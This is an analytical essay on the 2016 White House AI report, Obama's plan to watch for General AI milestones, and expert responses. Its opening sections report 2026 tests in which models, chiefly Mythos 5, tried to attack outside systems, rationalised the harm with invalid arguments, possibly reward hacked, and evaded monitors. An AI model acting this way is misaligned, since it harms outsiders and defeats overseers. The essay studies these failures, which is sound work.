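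With more clarifications, Mythos 5 more often answered correctly, when asked, that continuing would harm a real person. Yet it still carried on in all 25 replays that included all 16 clarifications. When the researchers also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it carried on in only 3 of 25.

The team also ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios to see whether the incident was isolated. The table shows the share of runs in which each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the main reason given in its written reasoning when it did not try.

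| Model | Attempts | Main reason for not proceeding |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |

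GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both have a perfect score, but GPT-5.5 gave up mainly because an attack looked difficult. A more capable model with the same tendencies might not give up. A tester who followed Moore's advice and recorded only whether the bad outcome occurred would miss this difference between the two models.

Anthropic's newer models did much better than Mythos 5, but they also noted much more often that they might be in a test of their alignment, meaning whether they act as their developers intend. Mythos 5 did so in only 2 percent of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore could not tell whether the newer models had become safer or only better at recognising tests. The test could also make a model look less safe than it is. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89 percent of runs that its results were fabricated, so it might have behaved better with real people at risk.

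### What carried over from 2016

The five problems in the 2016 paper were a good guide to what happened. The maintainer was much like the vase, since the model's task gave it no reason to protect him or her. Amodei and colleagues had suggested limiting exploration to settings where people can recover from the worst mistake, but AISI let the model explore where it could reach the real internet. The difference between Mythos 5's answers and its actions may be a case of distributional shift. Its training may have worked for direct questions but carried over badly to long, difficult tasks, though Järviniemi and colleagues could not check this because they lacked details of the training.

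They also suspect that training favoured reasoning that let the model finish its task, whether or not the reasoning was sound. All the clearly invalid arguments they found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. If they are right, this is close to reward hacking, but their evidence is indirect.

Scalable oversight has become a problem of volume. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) concerns four cases in which Claude models got into real outside systems during tests. The company's first search, of about 141,000 records, missed one of them. It then searched about 481 million records and had Claude review the 9.2 million that an initial scan picked out. It found no further cases as serious, but it was relying on one AI model to check the conduct of others.

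The report's diagnosis of the five problems has held up less well than the list itself. The report summed them up as a question of how to give intelligent machines "common sense", because a robot might mop very well but not know to keep a wet mop away from a socket. Mythos 5 had this kind of knowledge. It could often say that an attack would harm a real person, and it went ahead anyway, so teaching it more about the world would probably not have been enough.

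The model's use of language also created a difficulty that the cleaning robot didn't. In one of Anthropic's incidents, a model's written reasoning made its misconduct look acceptable, so a monitor would probably have missed it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) called the conduct in the British test "a severe form of dishonesty". The closest example in the 2016 list is a robot that hides from people so they can't show it new messes.

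Work on present systems can reveal gaps like these. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) matched three of the five problems with real cases and looked for difficulties that the original framework did not adequately address. But some present risks are more useful as preparation than others. Work on reward hacking and computer security was clearly relevant to the events of 2026, while it is less clear how protecting medical records would have helped anyone understand a model that invents identities. The committee listed security, privacy and safety together and did not consider which would be the best preparation.

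### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Evaluators now have to judge whether present methods are good enough for the most capable models. UK AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* calls alignment tests "still nascent", because they have to establish what a model will do, not just what it can do. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* argues that testing before release is necessary but can't be the main safeguard. It notes that the most worrying behaviour of an earlier Mythos model appeared only once Anthropic's staff were using it, and recommends gradual release, live monitoring and procedures for handling incidents. Engineers in other fields already work this way, so the committee was probably right to refer AI developers to them.

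Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in the company's models was low. It listed several limitations, including that models might recognise tests more often than the company believed and that their abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as they grew.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR reviewers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but not with much of its argument. They judged that the risk was probably low mainly because the models had limited capabilities, and gave less credit to safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version made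 them think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though Jurkovic and colleagues state that it removed nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions. Their judgment counts against the capacity claim, because limited capability can't protect anyone from a superintelligent machine. Preparation for one has to come from the safeguards and training that they found less convincing.

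## President Obama's remarks and the plan to watch for milestones

Apart from funding research, the National Science and Technology Council's only plan for General AI was to watch for it. President Obama described much the same plan in an interview that *Wired* published on 12 October 2016, the day the report came out. He was more open than the committee about why he thought watching would be enough, so his remarks are useful for examining how the plan could fail.

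### The *Wired* interview

Obama was guest-editing *Wired*'s November issue. As MIT News reported, he chose Joi Ito, the director of the MIT Media Lab, to discuss AI with him, and the magazine's editor-in-chief, Scott Dadich, moderated. According to Futurism's *Obama*, an article about the interview, the three had met at the White House in August, when the drafters were presumably still working on the report.

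Obama distinguished specialized AI, which already had uses in medicine, transport and electricity supply, from the "generalized" kind that people know from science fiction. In those stories, he said, computers become smarter than people, decide that people aren't very useful, and drug them to keep them content or trap them in the Matrix. Crosbie's *Obama Reassures USA* quotes him as saying that "we're still a reasonably long way away from that". Obama said this was his impression from talking to his top science advisers. Holdren, who signed the report's covering letter, was presumably one of them, so the president's view adds no independent support to the committee's forecast.

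Obama still thought the scenario was worth thinking about, because it "stretches our imaginations" and raises questions about choice and free will that also matter for specialized AI. His view that imagining distant risks would help people with present technology is almost the reverse of the committee's claim that work on present risks would build the capacity to handle distant ones. Both could be true, but Obama's reason would be just as good if General AI were impossible, so it isn't a reason to prepare for General AI.

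Obama had told his national security team, "don't worry as much yet about machines taking over the world". He wanted them to worry about terrorists, criminals and hostile governments breaking into computer systems. He considered this an extension of existing cybersecurity work, against attackers who would soon be much better at breaking in. One of his examples was a self-teaching program designed only to get the nuclear codes and launch missiles.

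The word "yet" implied that the instruction was temporary, though Obama didn't say what would end it. He took a similar view of regulation. Futurism quotes him as wanting "a relatively light touch" from government and heavy investment in research. He expected officials to become more involved as technologies matured and had to fit into existing rules.

None of this depends on the claim that policy should be almost the same whether or not the fears about superintelligence are justified. Obama was setting priorities, and in 2016 hackers were a more urgent problem than runaway machines. An official could agree with him and still want a different policy if the fears were justified.

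### "See it coming and figure it out"

Obama's clearest statement about preparing for General AI is a remark that MIRI reprinted. He mentioned Elon Musk's concern about superintelligent machines and said there was "some prudence in thinking about benchmarks" that would show general intelligence developing. Whether it took three decades or five, "our kids, or our grandkids" could then "see it coming and figure it out". He acknowledged that it might never come, since some people thought the problem was much harder than others claimed.

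Ito had a similar idea. He told Obama that General AI would need a dozen or two breakthroughs and that people could monitor when these were likely to happen. Obama joked that somebody should stand close to the power cord.

Obama's remark is partly circular: if people can see General AI coming, they will be able to see it coming. It also expresses the belief that they will then figure it out. This belief assumes that warning signs will appear, that people will recognise them, and that enough time will remain to act.

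Warning signs are likely if AI improves gradually and in public, but less likely if progress speeds up sharply inside one company. People could also watch for the wrong milestones. The missile-launching program Obama described would not need general intelligence, so a government that relied on benchmarks for general intelligence would get no warning of it.

Even experts can struggle to recognise a sign of superior ability. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. Crosbie recalls that one of its moves was so unlike anything a human would try that other professionals took it for a glitch. People also tend to discount an achievement once a machine has managed it. In its response to the White House consultation, the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, quoted the AI pioneer John McCarthy as saying, "As soon as it works, no one calls it AI anymore."

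Obama's remark depended mostly on an assumption about time. A country with thirty years' warning can train a generation of researchers and negotiate treaties, but with two years' warning it has to rely mostly on what already exists. His remark also depended on the problem being solvable in the time left, which he took for granted.

Someone can be fairly confident of each assumption and still have little reason to rely on all three. Suppose warning signs have an 80 percent chance of appearing, people have an 80 percent chance of recognising any that do, and there is then an 80 percent chance that enough time remains. The chance that everything goes right is:

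0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 51 percent

These figures are only illustrative, but they show why a plan that sounds sensible at every step may have little more than an even chance of working.

Obama described a more demanding approach elsewhere in the interview, in a passage that Schneier (2016) posted on his security blog in *President Obama Talks About AI Risk, Cybersecurity, and More*. He said he spent a lot of time worrying about pandemics. Walls can't keep out an airborne flu, he said, so countries need working public health systems, triggers that alert them when a disease is emerging, and quick procedures for making vaccines. He thought this model might also help with cybersecurity and "the AI threats".

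A trigger for flu is useful because laboratories and health workers are ready to respond to it. Likewise, a benchmark for General AI is useful only if somebody has worked out beforehand what to do when a machine reaches it. Obama's remark on prudence left that job to his grandchildren's generation. The comparison with disease is also a little too comforting, because health officials have learned from many earlier epidemics, but nobody has ever controlled a superintelligent machine.

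### Three kinds of milestone

The committee assigned the subcommittee that had drafted the report to watch for milestones. When the drafters asked researchers what to watch for, the answers fell into three groups, each based on a different theory of what Narrow AI was missing.

Some researchers thought Narrow AI would gradually broaden until a single system could handle a wide range of loosely structured tasks. The report's example of a milestone was a housecleaning robot "as capable as a person at the full range of routine housecleaning tasks". Housecleaning is easy for most adults but hard to specify, since every home is different and nobody can list everything a cleaner might have to deal with.

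Others thought the trouble was that AI consisted of separate methods, each good for different applications. They expected General AI to come from unifying these methods. A milestone would be a single method that could handle a range of applications that had previously needed several methods.

Researchers who doubted both theories expected progress from solving particular technical problems. They most often mentioned transfer learning, or using what a system has learned from one task to help it learn another. The drafters imagined a model that had learned to translate English into Spanish and could therefore learn much more quickly to translate Chinese into French or write poetry in Russian.

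Only the housecleaning robot has a clear standard, because an observer can compare it with a human cleaner. *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* does not specify how many applications a unified method had to cover, or how much faster "much more quickly" was. Officials could therefore agree on the facts and still disagree about whether a milestone had been reached. The milestones also rest on competing theories of how General AI would develop. If it comes from unifying methods, for example, a good housecleaning robot might appear only afterwards, too late to be a warning.

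The report suggested that, besides repeating surveys of experts, the government could follow progress through forecasting tournaments such as prediction markets, in which people have a financial reason to be accurate. It could also analyse trends in patents and scientific papers, which the National Science and Technology Council said could often predict new technology accurately. That claim is surprisingly confident, given that the passage's first footnote compares forecasts of more than ten years to coin-flips. The methods may work better over a few years, which would still help the government spot a milestone shortly before it arrives.

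### Recommendations 10 to 12

The Council turned these ideas into three recommendations. Under Recommendation 10, the subcommittee should monitor AI and report regularly to senior members of the administration, especially about milestones. It should update the list of milestones as knowledge advances and expert opinion changes, and consider reporting to the public "when appropriate". Recommendation 11 covers the state of AI in other countries. In Recommendation 12, the Council asked companies to keep the government informed of their general progress, including any milestones they were likely to reach soon.

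This was a sensible start, and Recommendation 12 is better than it may look, because companies usually know what their systems can do months before anyone else does. But the Council attached no action to any milestone, so its plan covered part of the trigger in Obama's public health model and none of the response. A senior official who learned that a single method had replaced several would have had no guidance on whether to fund more safety research, call a meeting or do nothing.

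In 2016 most basic AI research came from universities and from commercial laboratories that regularly published their results. The Council warned that if competition made those laboratories more secretive, monitoring could become harder and public concern might grow.

They were right about the secrecy. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it withheld the model's size and training details, citing both competition and safety. This secrecy weakens any forecast that relies on published papers. It also makes Recommendation 12 more important, since the government can no longer learn much by reading journals. Companies can tell officials in confidence what they keep from rivals, but the Council proposed no legal duty to report, and companies have less reason to volunteer information if regulation is the likely result.

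### Which milestones machines have reached

Ten years later, most of the list is out of date because machines have done what was on it.

| Kind of milestone | The drafters' example | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Broader, less structured tasks | A robot that cleans a house as well as a person | Not reached by late 2025, though AI can do a growing share of office work |
| One method replacing many | None given | Reached for language, software and mathematics |
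| A specific advance, such as transfer learning | A translation model that quickly learns other languages or Russian poetry | Reached |

Part of the translation example came true in November 2016, a month after the report. Google researchers described a system that had learned to translate between Japanese and English and between Korean and English. It could then translate between Japanese and Korean, although it had never trained on that pair. The system had transferred what it learned to a new task, but it could only translate, so it was little evidence that General AI was near.

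A more important case followed in 2018, when researchers at OpenAI and Google trained models on large amounts of ordinary text and found that the models could then learn many separate language tasks with little further training. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, builds on this work. A subcommittee watching for transfer learning would therefore have had about four years' notice of the systems that made AI a major political subject. This is good evidence for Obama's assumption that warning signs will appear, but weaker evidence that people will recognize them, because somebody in 2018 would have had to see why this result mattered so much more than the one in 2016.

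The same line of work largely produced the unified method now used for translation, programming and mathematical proof. By the committee's test, officials therefore have more reason to expect General AI than when the report came out.

The housecleaning robot has taken longer. When 1X began taking orders for a household robot in October 2025, the company still planned to have people remotely guide the robot through chores it had not learned. AI has advanced faster at office work, though agents still do worse than professionals on many of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index.

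To make a bed, a robot needs good hands, a sense of balance and a battery that lasts, none of which is part of the committee's definition of General AI. A system could match people at every cognitive task and still be unable to make a bed, so a government that waited for a bed-making robot before taking General AI seriously might wait too long.

### What became of the monitoring plan

The Obama administration had 100 days left when it published the recommendations, so others would have to carry them out. The subcommittee continued under the Trump administration. In May 2018 it became the working arm of a new Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, made up of more senior officials. The new committee focused mainly on coordinating federal research and keeping the United States ahead in AI. Recommendation 10 called for reports to senior officials and made public ones optional, so outsiders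 cannot easily tell how closely the subcommittee followed it.

The most serious attempt to put something like Recommendation 12 into practice was an executive order that President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, seven years after the report. It required companies to tell the government when they were training a model with more than 10^26 calculations, and to share the results of their safety tests. No known model had used that much computation at the time.

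The order's computing threshold was a very different trigger from the 2016 milestones. Officials can know how much computing power a company plans to use before the model exists, but they can observe transfer learning only in a finished system. However, computing power is a poor measure of ability, since better methods let a smaller training run produce an equally capable model. Still, the order gave companies a definite duty once they exceeded the threshold, which the committee had not done.

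President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. It was the first large federal response to ChatGPT, but it came 11 months after ChatGPT's release and lasted less than 15 months. This record gives reason to doubt Obama's assumption that a government will make good use of a warning.

Some of the monitoring survived in the Commerce Department, where the Biden administration had founded an AI Safety Institute. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in August 2024 to let the institute test their new models before release. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and made it the industry's main government contact for testing. In its AI Action Plan the following month, the administration told the centre to evaluate the most advanced models for national security risks. In September 2025 the centre published a comparison of American models with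 those of the Chinese company DeepSeek, the kind of work Recommendation 11 called for.

The centre has technical staff who test models directly, so it can learn things that a subcommittee of officials from twenty agencies could not. But it has relied on voluntary agreements and focused mainly on national security, not the approach of General AI. Kamala Harris evidently thought this was too little. *Barack Obama* (Gil, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the former vice president called on Congress to create a "federal entity" for oversight and independent testing.

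### What Obama has said since leaving office

Obama returned to the subject at length in an interview with The Verge, hours after Biden signed his order. According to The Verge's summary of the episode, *Barack Obama on AI, free speech, and the future of the internet*, he had been talking to the Biden administration and technology leaders about how to regulate AI. In an excerpt that AIPressRoom reposted, he recalled asking Holdren and John Podesta, a former White House chief of staff, to gather experts. He may have conflated two projects, since Podesta led the administration's 2014 study of big data and left the White House early in 2015.

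Slashdot's *Former President Obama Warns 'Disruptive' AI May Require Rethinking Jobs* reports that, after leaving office, Obama thought democracies had to be "a little more intentional" about technology that came mainly from private companies. He thought the world might need common standards across borders, and he hoped governments would teach people that AI is "a tool, not a buddy". His main example was economic. He asked what anyone should tell young people entering the legal profession if ChatGPT could write a research memo better than a lawyer with three or four years' experience.

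Obama went further in conversations with young leaders from his foundation's programmes. The Obama Foundation's *President Obama calls for public oversight of AI, warns of disruption ahead* quotes him as expecting AI to be more disruptive than social media. He wanted a "public regulatory structure" to steer it, and said he had not yet seen an effective one. He suggested lost jobs, safeguards for AI agents and ways to mark fabricated content as issues for public attention. These are mostly the nearer-term problems he had put first in 2016, although AI agents that act on their own were not among his main worries then.

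Obama's tone changed in September 2026. Two Anthropic researchers had just warned that rapid progress could lead to human extinction, and AI agents had broken into outside computer systems. On 10 September, at a private fundraiser with House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries, Obama described AI as "moving very fast in private hands" and potentially dangerous "if we don't get on top of it". Reuters' *Obama voices caution on AI, urges Democrats to tackle it, NYT says* (2026) reports that he urged Jeffries to prepare a framework for a public debate on AI if the party won the House. He also wanted 2028 presidential candidates to put AI at the centre of their campaigns. Associated Press' *While Barack Obama urges Democrats to make AI a campaign issue* (2026) quotes more of the transcript, in which he told Democrats to offer voters a plan for safety, protecting children and dealing with job losses.

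Two days later Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called on AI companies to slow their work on more capable models. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI agreed. On 14 September Obama welcomed this as a "good and necessary first step". Gil quotes him as rejecting both the belief that AI will bring a techno-utopia and the belief that it will inevitably destroy humanity. He wrote that whether AI brought medical breakthroughs or catastrophe would depend on choices people were making now, and that the industry should not make those choices alone. He wanted Washington to become "proactive" and to produce laws and regulations on "serious safety concerns". Hindustan Times' *Obama backs AI slowdown as Trump rejects tighter guardrails* (2026) adds that he had followed AI for more than a decade and considered its potential impact "not overhyped".

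Much of this is compatible with what he told *Wired*. He had recommended a light touch for a young technology and more government involvement as it matured, and AI had since matured a great deal. He had never dismissed the long-term fears, and he still refused to treat disaster as likely or inevitable. He didn't say whether his safety concerns were about machines escaping control, people misusing them, or both.

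Obama now seems to think there is less time. In 2016 he expected children and grandchildren to deal with General AI, decades later. Ten years after that, he was asking politicians of his own generation and the next for laws. One of them, Jeffries, had already been in the House for more than three years when Obama spoke with Dadich and Ito.

Events that week also showed that Obama had been too ready to assume people would recognise a warning. The heads of three leading AI companies had publicly agreed that development should slow down, about as visible a warning as an industry can give. But according to the Associated Press, Trump told reporters in Ireland that "negative forces" were raising things that wouldn't happen, and that whoever won the AI race with China would win overall. Trump called the fears a hoax on the day of Obama's statement.

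## How AI-risk researchers and sceptics responded in 2016

Both sides of the superintelligence debate put their case to the White House before the committee published its view. The consultation closed on 22 July 2016, and OSTP's *Request for Information on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) collects the responses. Some were very short. One citizen asked whether any of the officials had seen *The Terminator*, and another welcomed the new artificial overlords. The professional societies, think tanks and research institutes wrote at more length, and they disagreed much more about the danger than about what the government should do.

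### What the sceptics told OSTP

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the largest society of AI researchers, told OSTP that most people in the field were "skeptical about the prospects" of superintelligent AI as Nick Bostrom had described it. It cited no survey to support this. It thought that successes on narrow, well-structured problems, such as AlphaGo's wins at Go, had misled people into believing that machines already had general intelligence. It did not want false fears to hold back research.

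AAAI was still concerned about control. It warned that AI systems can make decisions too quickly and on too large a scale for people to monitor, and that financial traders had already entered an "arms race" for speed. It suggested that the government consider limiting the speed and scale of machine decisions in some settings. Such limits would have interfered with AI companies more than anything MIRI or Bostrom's institute asked for that summer.

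The AI group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the largest computing society, wrote that superhuman AI was "decades away and might never be realized". It complained about media attention to "celebrity non-experts". It worried about exaggerated hopes as well as exaggerated fears, because people who overrate AI may use it carelessly where it doesn't work, and their disappointment can then lead to a backlash against research.

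The Washington organisations were blunter. The Niskanen Center wrote that doomsday scenarios belonged in science fiction and "high-school debate clubs", and advised officials to regulate only when harm became a realistic prospect. But it also quoted with approval the Future of Life Institute's view that supporting AI safety research was the best course. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank affiliated with the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, wanted OSTP to help dispel "alarmist myths", including the idea that AI might eradicate the human race.

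Nate Soares, MIRI's director, told OSTP that researchers were worried about machines that pursued their programmed goals too well, not about conscious ones. In the same consultation, the US Chamber of Commerce said that fears of rogue AI assume machines can become sentient and acquire a will of their own. This would be a good reply to someone who feared a robot rebellion, but it doesn't address the concern Soares described.

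Deborah Johnson of the University of Virginia and Mario Verdicchio of the University of Bergamo argued that a machine's program and hardware always limit what it can do, and that people choose both. Nobody can predict exactly where a robot vacuum cleaner will go, they wrote, but its owner can be sure that it won't fly, because it has neither the instructions nor the parts. They thought frightening forecasts leave out the decisions people would have to make along the way.

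This argument is convincing for vacuum cleaners but less reassuring for a machine with a very wide range of possible actions. A system that can only write computer code, for example, could still write code that does almost anything a computer can do. If the outcome depends on many human decisions, somebody has to know how to make them well, which is what the worried researchers wanted to study.

### What the worried researchers asked for

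Soares quoted a mathematical explanation of the danger from Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor and co-author of the leading AI textbook. Suppose a machine controls *n* quantities but its goal depends on only *k* of them, where *k* is smaller than *n*. The machine will often push the remaining quantities to extreme values, because its goal doesn't limit them. For example, a system told to keep a house warm at the lowest cost might shut off the ventilation, because heating fresh air costs money and its goal doesn't include air quality.

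Soares compared the problem to writing a tax code. Lawmakers often create unintended incentives, even though taxpayers have some goodwill and common sense. A machine might have neither, and it would act much faster. He proposed research on how to specify goals, how to make systems pursue them reliably, and how to make systems safe when their designers have made mistakes.

He also defended such research against the objection that it was premature. Mathematicians developed probability theory long before modern machine learning, he argued, and it now provides some of the best guarantees about how learning systems behave. He hoped other basic theory would prove similarly useful. The example shows that early theory can help, but not which theory is worth funding.

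Bostrom's response for the Future of Humanity Institute offered four "shovel ready" research topics. Two were scalable oversight and reward hacking. The third was interruptibility, or designing a machine so that it has no incentive to resist when people try to stop it. The fourth was value learning, or working out what people want when they don't say so directly and aren't perfectly rational. A machine that watched a smoker buy cigarettes every day should not conclude that the smoker doesn't want to quit.

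The institute told OSTP that regulating AI because of these concerns would be "extremely premature and undesirable". It thought the AI systems of the time were not nearly powerful enough to threaten society on such a scale, and might not be for decades. It asked the government to fund safety research and stay in touch with groups that study long-term risks.

The Future of Life Institute made the most specific funding proposal, recommending in two separate responses that at least 5 percent of AI funding go towards safety, robustness, interpretability and giving AI the right values. Five percent of federal spending on unclassified AI research in 2015 would have been about $55 million. The institute and MIRI also worried that developers who feared losing a race would cut corners on safety, and both wanted policies that encouraged developers to cooperate.

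Huw Price, a Cambridge philosopher who co-founded the university's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, cited I. J. Good's 1965 paper. Good took an estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth £100 billion to Britain, and guessed that an ultraintelligent machine might be worth a million times as much, or one "mega-Keynes". But he added that "the sign is uncertain", meaning that the effect might be enormously bad instead of good.

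Price thought that no single intervention would be enough, because the technology would keep changing. He asked for a standing body to monitor AI with an explicit focus on the long term, so that short-term concerns would not always take priority. He warned the government against leaving the issue to a later decade or generation on the grounds that it seemed like science fiction or less pressing than other AI issues.

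### Resemblances to the final text

Several positions in the White House report resemble what people had written to OSTP.

| White House report, October 2016 | Similar position in the consultation |
|---|---|
| General AI is at least decades away | ACM's AI group; the Future of Humanity Institute thought it possible "in the decades to come" |
| The long-term risks are "speculative" and familiar from science fiction | Niskanen Center |
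| Progress towards a mature field of AI safety engineering | AAAI |
| Research on longer-term capabilities and how to manage them | MIRI, the Future of Humanity Institute, the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI |
| Monitoring of progress in AI | Huw Price, the Future of Humanity Institute |

These resemblances do not show that any response influenced the drafters, who had heard many of the same ideas at their workshops. In one case, the White House influenced the response. The Niskanen Center supported its argument by quoting Ed Felten's statement, in the White House's May announcement, that AI was nothing like general human intelligence.

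The committee stated, without giving a source, that private-sector experts thought General AI was at least decades away. Google's DeepMind made a fairly similar forecast about one part of General AI, telling OSTP that AI would need several decades to take account of the social and cultural context that people use in their judgments. But Bostrom's response listed two of DeepMind's founders, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, among the experts who shared his long-term concerns, and Manuel Beltran of Boeing wrote that artificial general intelligence had "dubious benefits and ominous consequences". So even if companies agreed that General AI was decades away, they did not all conclude there was little to worry about.

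Price came close to the same-policies claim when he wrote that the government had a role likely to be beneficial "no matter how the field develops". However, he had in mind a permanent body devoted to long-term issues, whereas the committee gave the job of monitoring to a subcommittee with many other duties. The committee also set the long-term issue aside partly in favour of more pressing ones, which Price had called a mistake.

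### Why MIRI welcomed the report

On 20 October 2016, eight days after the report came out, MIRI called it "very promising" and its policy recommendations on general AI "reasonable". The formal recommendations do not cover general AI, so MIRI presumably meant the advice on page 8 and perhaps the plan to watch for milestones.

The simplest explanation is that MIRI agreed with the advice. Soares had told OSTP in July that he opposed broad regulation because experts were very uncertain about AI's future and AI research could save lives. He instead wanted the government to encourage technical research on safety and control. The committee also proposed no broad regulation, and it spoke of investing in research on longer-term capabilities.

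But this agreement was about near-term policy. Soares had argued that serious work should begin promptly because nobody knew when the breakthroughs would come, while the committee called the risks speculative and thought they should have "little impact on current policy". MIRI reprinted that passage in full without objecting, and in its summary quoted only the words about investing in research.

Most of the enthusiasm in MIRI's post was about the White House's attention to the subject. MIRI was pleased that officials had acknowledged the debate about AI risk, and found it "exciting to see substantive discussion" of general AI's effects on society. It also noted that the drafters had cited one of its papers. Its November newsletter, which the Future of Life Institute reposted, called it "a major development" that Obama and the White House report had discussed the intelligence explosion and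 Bostrom's book. The newsletter did not mention the committee's conclusions. Some relief was natural, since prominent AI researchers had been dismissing such worries only a year earlier.

MIRI may also have been polite for tactical reasons. The same newsletter opened with an appeal for the $160,000 that MIRI still needed for its 2017 plans, and a small charity had good reason to share encouraging news with donors and stay on friendly terms with officials. But there is no direct evidence of this, and MIRI had taken its position on regulation months before the report appeared. MIRI probably wrote "reasonable" because it agreed, and it wrote "very promising" mostly because it was being taken seriously. It could still have asked how much of the new research money would go to safety, since the committee had left that open.

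### Bill Hibbard's dissent

Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, who had been writing about superintelligence since his 2002 book *Super-Intelligent Machines*, was much less satisfied with the White House report. The report had noted that many people compared AI to mobile computing. In *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI*, Hibbard (2016) instead compared the promise of AI to the first appearance of life on Earth and the evolution of the human brain. He suspected that officials knew the mobile computing comparison was too modest and chose it to avoid alarming the public, but he gave no evidence for this.

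Hibbard expected growing inequality in intelligence rather than anything like *The Terminator*. He pointed out that human brains all have roughly the same intelligence, while artificial brains could differ as much in intelligence as ships do in size. He argued that if richer people can buy bigger brains, and bigger brains make them richer, a few minds will become far more intelligent than the rest. Ordinary people would then be unable to follow or take part in the most important policy discussions. He also expected people to have constant, intimate conversations with machines that could learn to manipulate them.

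He therefore wanted the public to have a right to know what every advanced AI system is for and how it works. By his account, the White House had recommended much less, mainly open data standards and transparency about how federally funded state and local systems make decisions. He blamed these weak recommendations on the low estimate of AI's impact.

Hibbard recognised that openness might help people build dangerous AI, but he argued that secrecy has dangers too, since Volkswagen had hidden its cheating on emissions tests in software that it kept as a trade secret. He wanted the government to search for powerful AI systems as it already searches for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. In his July response to OSTP, he had suggested that investigators could find such systems by their use of energy, computer chips and network capacity.

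The Volkswagen example slightly weakens Hibbard's complaint. Volkswagen's software was not superintelligent, so it gives officials a reason to want more transparency even if AI is no more important than mobile phones. Underestimating AI's future therefore can't fully explain the committee's modest recommendations. But a worldwide search for hidden AI systems would be expensive and intrusive, and it would make sense only if AI might become as dangerous as Hibbard thought. His proposal is therefore a better counterexample to the same-policies claim than anything MIRI suggested.

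### Computer scientists and the press

Many computer scientists seem to have been more interested in the rest of the report. Wright and Hager (2016), in *White House OSTP Report* on the Computing Community Consortium's blog, highlighted five recommendations, which covered responsible uses of AI, open data, federal agencies' ability to use AI, cybersecurity and basic research. They did not mention superintelligence. The consortium's priorities are unsurprising, since it had co-sponsored one of the workshops and represents people who depend on research grants.

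The Center for Data Innovation had also turned to other issues by the end of the year. *The White House Gets It Half Right on Artificial Intelligence* (New, 2016), a press release about the administration's December report on AI and jobs, quotes the centre's director, Daniel Castro, as saying the White House had become "progressively more supportive" of AI. The centre's remaining complaint was about the claim that AI increases inequality.

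News coverage of the October report gave the committee's conclusion on superintelligence but not its reasoning. Engadget's *The White House reveals proposals to research and fund AI* reported that general AI was decades away and quoted the line about "little impact on current policy". It left out the next sentence, where the committee said that policy should be almost the same even if the fears were justified. Popular Science's *The White House Sizes Up The Future Of Artificial Intelligence* had a subheading about how people could keep their jobs.

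Mlot's *White House* (2016), a PCMag story that Fox News carried, told readers in its headline not to "worry about killer robots". Mlot described the plans to collect better data and train federal employees, but said there was "no pressing need" to carry them out. She supported this by quoting the covering letter's forecast that human-level machines were very unlikely within 20 years. But agencies needed data and trained staff for the AI they already used, no matter how far away General AI was.

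"Killer robots" is also a common name for weapons that choose their own targets. The National Science and Technology Council took these seriously enough to devote its last recommendation to a government-wide policy on autonomous weapons. The headline therefore conflated a present military problem with a possible future risk.

Readers of this coverage would have thought that the White House was relaxed about superintelligence because it was a long way off. If they later came to expect General AI by 2030, they would have concluded that the White House's case no longer held. Few of them can have known about the report's claim that near-term policy should be almost the same whether or not fears of superintelligence were justified, which did not depend on the date.

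### Etzioni against Dafoe and Russell

In September 2016, while the White House was finishing its report, Oren Etzioni published an article in MIT Technology Review titled "No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity". He had asked the Fellows of AAAI, a group of distinguished AI researchers, when they thought superintelligence would arrive. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* gives the results and lists the article under a softer title, "Most Experts Say AI Isn't as Much of a Threat as You Might Think".

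Etzioni treated anything more than 25 years away as "beyond the foreseeable horizon". Since 92.5 percent of the Fellows who replied chose "more than 25 years" or "never", he concluded that few experts saw a threat.

Allan Dafoe, a Yale political scientist who was also working with Bostrom, and Stuart Russell replied in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* that Etzioni's survey had not asked about a threat. Russell had himself answered "more than 25 years" in the survey, though he was one of the best-known people warning about the danger. As evidence of concern, they used the responses of the most-cited authors in Müller and Bostrom's survey.

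| | Etzioni's survey, 2016 | Müller and Bostrom's most-cited authors, 2012–13 |
|---|---|---|
| Replies | 80 (41 percent) | 29 (29 percent) |
| Timing | Superintelligence within 10 years: 0%; in 10–25 years: 7.5%; in more than 25 years: 67.5%; never: 25% | Median of even odds for human-level AI by 2050 |
| Harm | Not asked | More than half gave at least a 15 percent chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome |

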